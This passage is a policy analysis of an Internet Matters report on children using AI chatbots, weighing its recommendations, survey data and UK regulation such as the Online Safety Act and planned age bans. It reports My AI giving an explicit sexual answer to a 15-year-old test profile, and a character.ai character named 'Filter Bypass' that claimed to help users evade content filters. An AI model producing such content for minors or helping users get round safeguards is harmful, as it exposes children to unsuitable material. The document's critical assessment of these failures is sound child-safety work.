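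The main demand on companies is safety by design, which means assessing and reducing risks to children while building a product, instead of adding protections after something goes wrong. Internet Matters also wants companies to review chatbots already on the market and, where necessary, to pause development. Most of the specific changes it proposes correspond to a problem the researchers found:

| What the researchers found | What Internet Matters recommends | What the finding leaves open |
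|---|---|---|
| All three services accepted a false date of birth | Compulsory age assurance | Which method would work |
| My AI refused a question about sex once and answered it explicitly another time | Content filters graded by age | What children of each age should see |
| My AI named no source of help with weight loss | Signposting to trusted services in the child's country | Whether children would use them |
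| My AI named no source for its facts, and the services' terms were hard for children to follow | Child-friendly terms, pop-ups about sources and fact-checking tips | Whether children would read them |
| ChatGPT had no parental controls, and the others had few | Content settings, activity summaries, alerts and time limits | Whether these would reduce harm |

Of the report's recommendations, the one on signposting has the strongest support from the test. The results showed that a chatbot could point a child to suitable help, as ChatGPT did by linking to Childline, but also that one might give only a vague answer, as My AI did.

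The results support the recommendation for age-graded filters less well. My AI treated the same question differently on two occasions although Elizabeth's age had not changed, and grading content by age would not fix that inconsistency. Internet Matters gives the example of a seven-year-old and a 17-year-old getting different information, but none of the three services allows seven-year-olds, and effective age checks would keep them out. The example therefore makes sense only if companies also build chatbots for younger children.

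The researchers also found "Filter Bypass", a character on character.ai that claimed to help users get around the site's filters and had more than 180,000 interactions. The interaction count doesn't show how many users were children or whether the method worked, but a company reviewing its product for risks to children should have found a character with that name.

Pop-ups about sources would mainly help when a chatbot had searched the web, since it usually can't trace what it learned in training.

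Time limits are based on a worry that 62% of the surveyed parents shared, not on the test, which produced no findings about overuse. The proposed alerts, which would tell parents when a child asks about something "potentially concerning", could also do harm if they covered too many topics. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, supports parental controls. But it warns against making companies collect logs of children's conversations, because some young people ask chatbots about sexuality or health when they feel unsafe raising these subjects in person. A real 15-year-old might not ask Elizabeth's question about sex if her parents would hear about it.

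### What the survey adds

Internet Matters relies on its survey to estimate how many children ask chatbots for advice and trust it, because the test can't measure either. Of the children who had used a chatbot, 23% had sought advice from one and 51% were confident that its advice was true. Forty percent had no concerns about following the advice, and another 36% were unsure whether they should be concerned. Among vulnerable users, 50% had no concerns.

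These figures and the poor answers in the test make a reasonable case for better safeguards, but the figures describe different groups. The 40% is a share of all child users, including those who had never asked a chatbot for advice. Internet Matters does not give a separate figure for the 23% who had.

The figure for vulnerable children is less precise. If it covers the 133 vulnerable users in the sample, its margin of error is between eight and nine percentage points either way. Vulnerable children are probably more trusting than other children, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

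Knowing that chatbots make mistakes may not make children more careful. A 14-year-old boy said a chatbot sometimes gave him inaccurate information, but this "doesn't change how I interact with it too much".

The survey also supports the recommendation to teach children about AI throughout their schooling. Fifty-seven percent of children had discussed AI with a teacher or their school. The figure was 64% for children in households earning more than about £50,000 a year and 48% for those in households earning £10,000–50,000. Teaching all children about AI could narrow that gap, although the survey can't show whether it would make them safer.

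Although 62% of parents worried about the accuracy of AI-generated information, only about a fifth of the 2,000 surveyed had talked to their child about judging whether it was true. Internet Matters reports this share as 34% because it counts only the 1,146 parents who had discussed AI with their children at all. However, some of those surveyed had children as young as three.

### Whether the products were designed for children

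The recommendations depend on the broader claim that children are using chatbots "often on platforms not built for them". The difficult terms of service and the sexually explicit character on Elizabeth's home page support this claim. But the companies had made some provision for teenagers. Character.ai promised filters on their accounts, and Snapchat let parents block My AI. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the companies accepted teenagers as users and gave them unreliable protections.

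The broad claim is literally true for a 12-year-old like Ben, because the services' rules excluded him. That could be a reason to keep him out or to build something suitable for him, and the test can't show which would be better.

A bad answer is weak evidence of how a company designed its chatbot, because even chatbots made for children can give bad answers. In the focus groups, children said educational chatbots gave them wrong or conflicting information. Some found these chatbots less useful than ChatGPT and went back to it. Making a chatbot for children will not help much if they prefer to use the adult product.

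The researchers did not test any of their proposed remedies, so their results can't show which would work. SAFE-Teen came closer to doing so by giving models the user's age range and safety instructions, which reduced failures but left many.

In its summary, Internet Matters also writes that children saw explicit content "despite AI chatbot providers knowing their users' age". This overstates what the companies knew, because they had Elizabeth's real age but a false one for Ben, and had checked neither. Internet Matters later recommends age assurance "so providers know the age of children on their platforms", which implies that providers did not already know.

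It would be accurate to write that both profiles gave the companies an age under 18. That is still a serious criticism because, according to the report, the companies' terms prohibited such content for child users, and a 14-year-old is a child.

### The dispute over compulsory age checks

Internet Matters wants the government to require age assurance from any chatbot that is not built specifically for children. ITIF, writing in August 2026, opposes age checks for all users. Its paper concerns US bills, and some of its arguments rest on the US Constitution, but its practical objections also apply in the UK:

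- Identity checks make people reveal who they are before they can use a service.
- Some adults have no government ID.
- Rules that cover only "sexual" or "violent" conversations are hard to apply. People may disagree, for example, about whether a conversation on sexual orientation is sexual.
- Parents may be better placed than a company to judge which chatbots suit their child.
- Children often find ways around bans.

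ITIF prefers a "child flag" that a parent would turn on in a device's settings. The device would then signal to apps and websites that the user is underage, and those with age-restricted content would have to block that content. Companies would not need to collect more personal information.

The flag would work only if parents used it. The 14-year-old who opened a character.ai account with his mother's age said that she normally entered her own age on apps for him so that he wouldn't have to wait years for access. A parent like her might well leave the flag off. As ITIF describes it, the flag also identifies a user only as underage, so it could not support different filters for a seven-year-old and a 17-year-old.

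The privacy objection is strongest against identity documents, which Internet Matters does not specifically demand. ITIF itself says AI age estimation protects privacy better. It cites a 99.3% "positive rate" for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, a company that estimates age from faces, but does not explain what counts as positive. If the system only has to place a 17-year-old below 25, for example, it could score well without being able to tell teenagers from young adults.

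The UK government has tried to reassure adults about age checks under its planned ban on social media for under-16s. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), many adults won't need a new check because they have an account more than 16 years old, a linked credit card or an email address whose owner's age has been verified. ChatGPT users could not rely on the age of their accounts, because ChatGPT launched only in 2022.

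Even accurate checks could have drawbacks. Internet Matters concedes that restrictions can push children towards "riskier digital spaces", including smaller services with no moderation. It cites its own research into children's views on social media restrictions, which is weak evidence of what they would do. The concern is common, though. The UK government's *Landmark consultation seeks views on major measures to protect children* notes that children's charities had warned that a blanket social media ban could drive children elsewhere. Ministers wrote in the consultation itself, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), that any new approach must reduce harm overall and not encourage children to visit less well-regulated sites.

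Teenagers have less reason to leave a chatbot if an age check moves them to a safer version than if it shuts them out. The test results strongly support requiring companies to protect anyone who says they are under 18. The reason to check everyone else's age is that some children lie about theirs, but the test can't show how many.

### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

In July 2025 it was unclear how far the Online Safety Act applied to chatbots. An Ofcom representative had told Parliament in April that the Act covered them "in some circumstances but not necessarily all". Ofcom's child-protection codes, also published in April, contained no specific measures on generative AI because Ofcom wanted more evidence. The Act's child safety duties took effect after the researchers had finished, so the test can't show whether they changed anything.

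Internet Matters asked the government to clarify the position. It also called for stronger enforcement of the Children's code, which sets data-protection standards for online services. However, the test provides little evidence about how the companies used children's data.

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (December 2025) explains that the Act covers a chatbot that is, or is part of, a service that lets users share content with one another, searches more than one website or database, or publishes pornographic images, video or audio. The Act doesn't cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple sites and it can't generate pornography.

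Ofcom does not apply these rules to the three products by name, but their likely positions are fairly clear:

- My AI is part of Snapchat, where users exchange messages and pictures, so the Act should cover it.
- Character.ai lets users create and share characters, which Ofcom had already identified in 2024 as something that could bring a chatbot within the Act.
- ChatGPT probably counts as a search service when it searches the web. A chatbot that answered only from its training could fall outside.

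The Act requires services to assess and reduce risks, so a bad answer from a chatbot it covers is not necessarily a breach. My AI's explicit reply was text, whereas the category for pornography publishers concerns images, video and audio.

Ministers acknowledged the gap in a letter of 2 March 2026. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) described the Act's application to generative AI as "uneven" and proposed a power to bring unregulated services within it. The power covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or assist "priority offences", which are serious crimes listed in the Act. It would do little about a chatbot that gives a child legal but harmful advice on rapid weight loss.

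Critics of the proposal included Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons. He said chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate an Act that was already too prescriptive. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes a critic who objected to how broad ministers' new powers would be.

The power became law on 29 April 2026 in the Crime and Policing Act. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, says this "only lays the groundwork" because ministers must still make the detailed rules. A second law enacted that day, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, lets the government restrict children's access to whole services or particular features. This second power better suits the problems in the test because it does not depend on the content being illegal.

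### The government's plans for chatbots and Snapchat

In June 2026 the government announced that it would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content. It would also stop other chatbots from offering children features that enable sexually explicit content or sexual role-play. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology repeated the plan in its July response to the consultation, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), and promised further regulations within a year.

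This might have prevented My AI's answer to Elizabeth, depending on the wording. An explicit description of a sexual position is clearly unsuitable for a 15-year-old, but Snap could argue that an occasional failure in a general chatbot is not a "feature". The restriction on sexual content would not affect advice about weight loss.

These plans resemble some of the report's recommendations, but the similarity does not show that the report influenced them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology quotes Internet Matters in its July response, but the quotation comes from the organisation's submission to the consultation and is unrelated to the chatbot test. In it, a 16-year-old girl describes using her phone at 3am on a school night.

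The social media ban may do more to change who can use My AI. On 7 December 2026, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026) announced regulations that will require "highly-effective age checks" to keep under-16s off certain platforms from 26 May 2027. The government expects the ban to cover Snapchat, but Ofcom will not publish the list of platforms until May.

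If Snapchat is on the list, neither Elizabeth nor Ben should be able to have an account, so both would lose My AI. Sixteen- and 17-year-olds could still use it, though the overnight curfew planned for their age group would presumably block it between midnight and 6am unless they turned the curfew off.

The ban targets platforms where users view other people's content and which have endless feeds or similar features, so it does not appear to cover ChatGPT. A 15-year-old who loses access to My AI could take the same questions to ChatGPT or to a smaller companion app with weaker protections.
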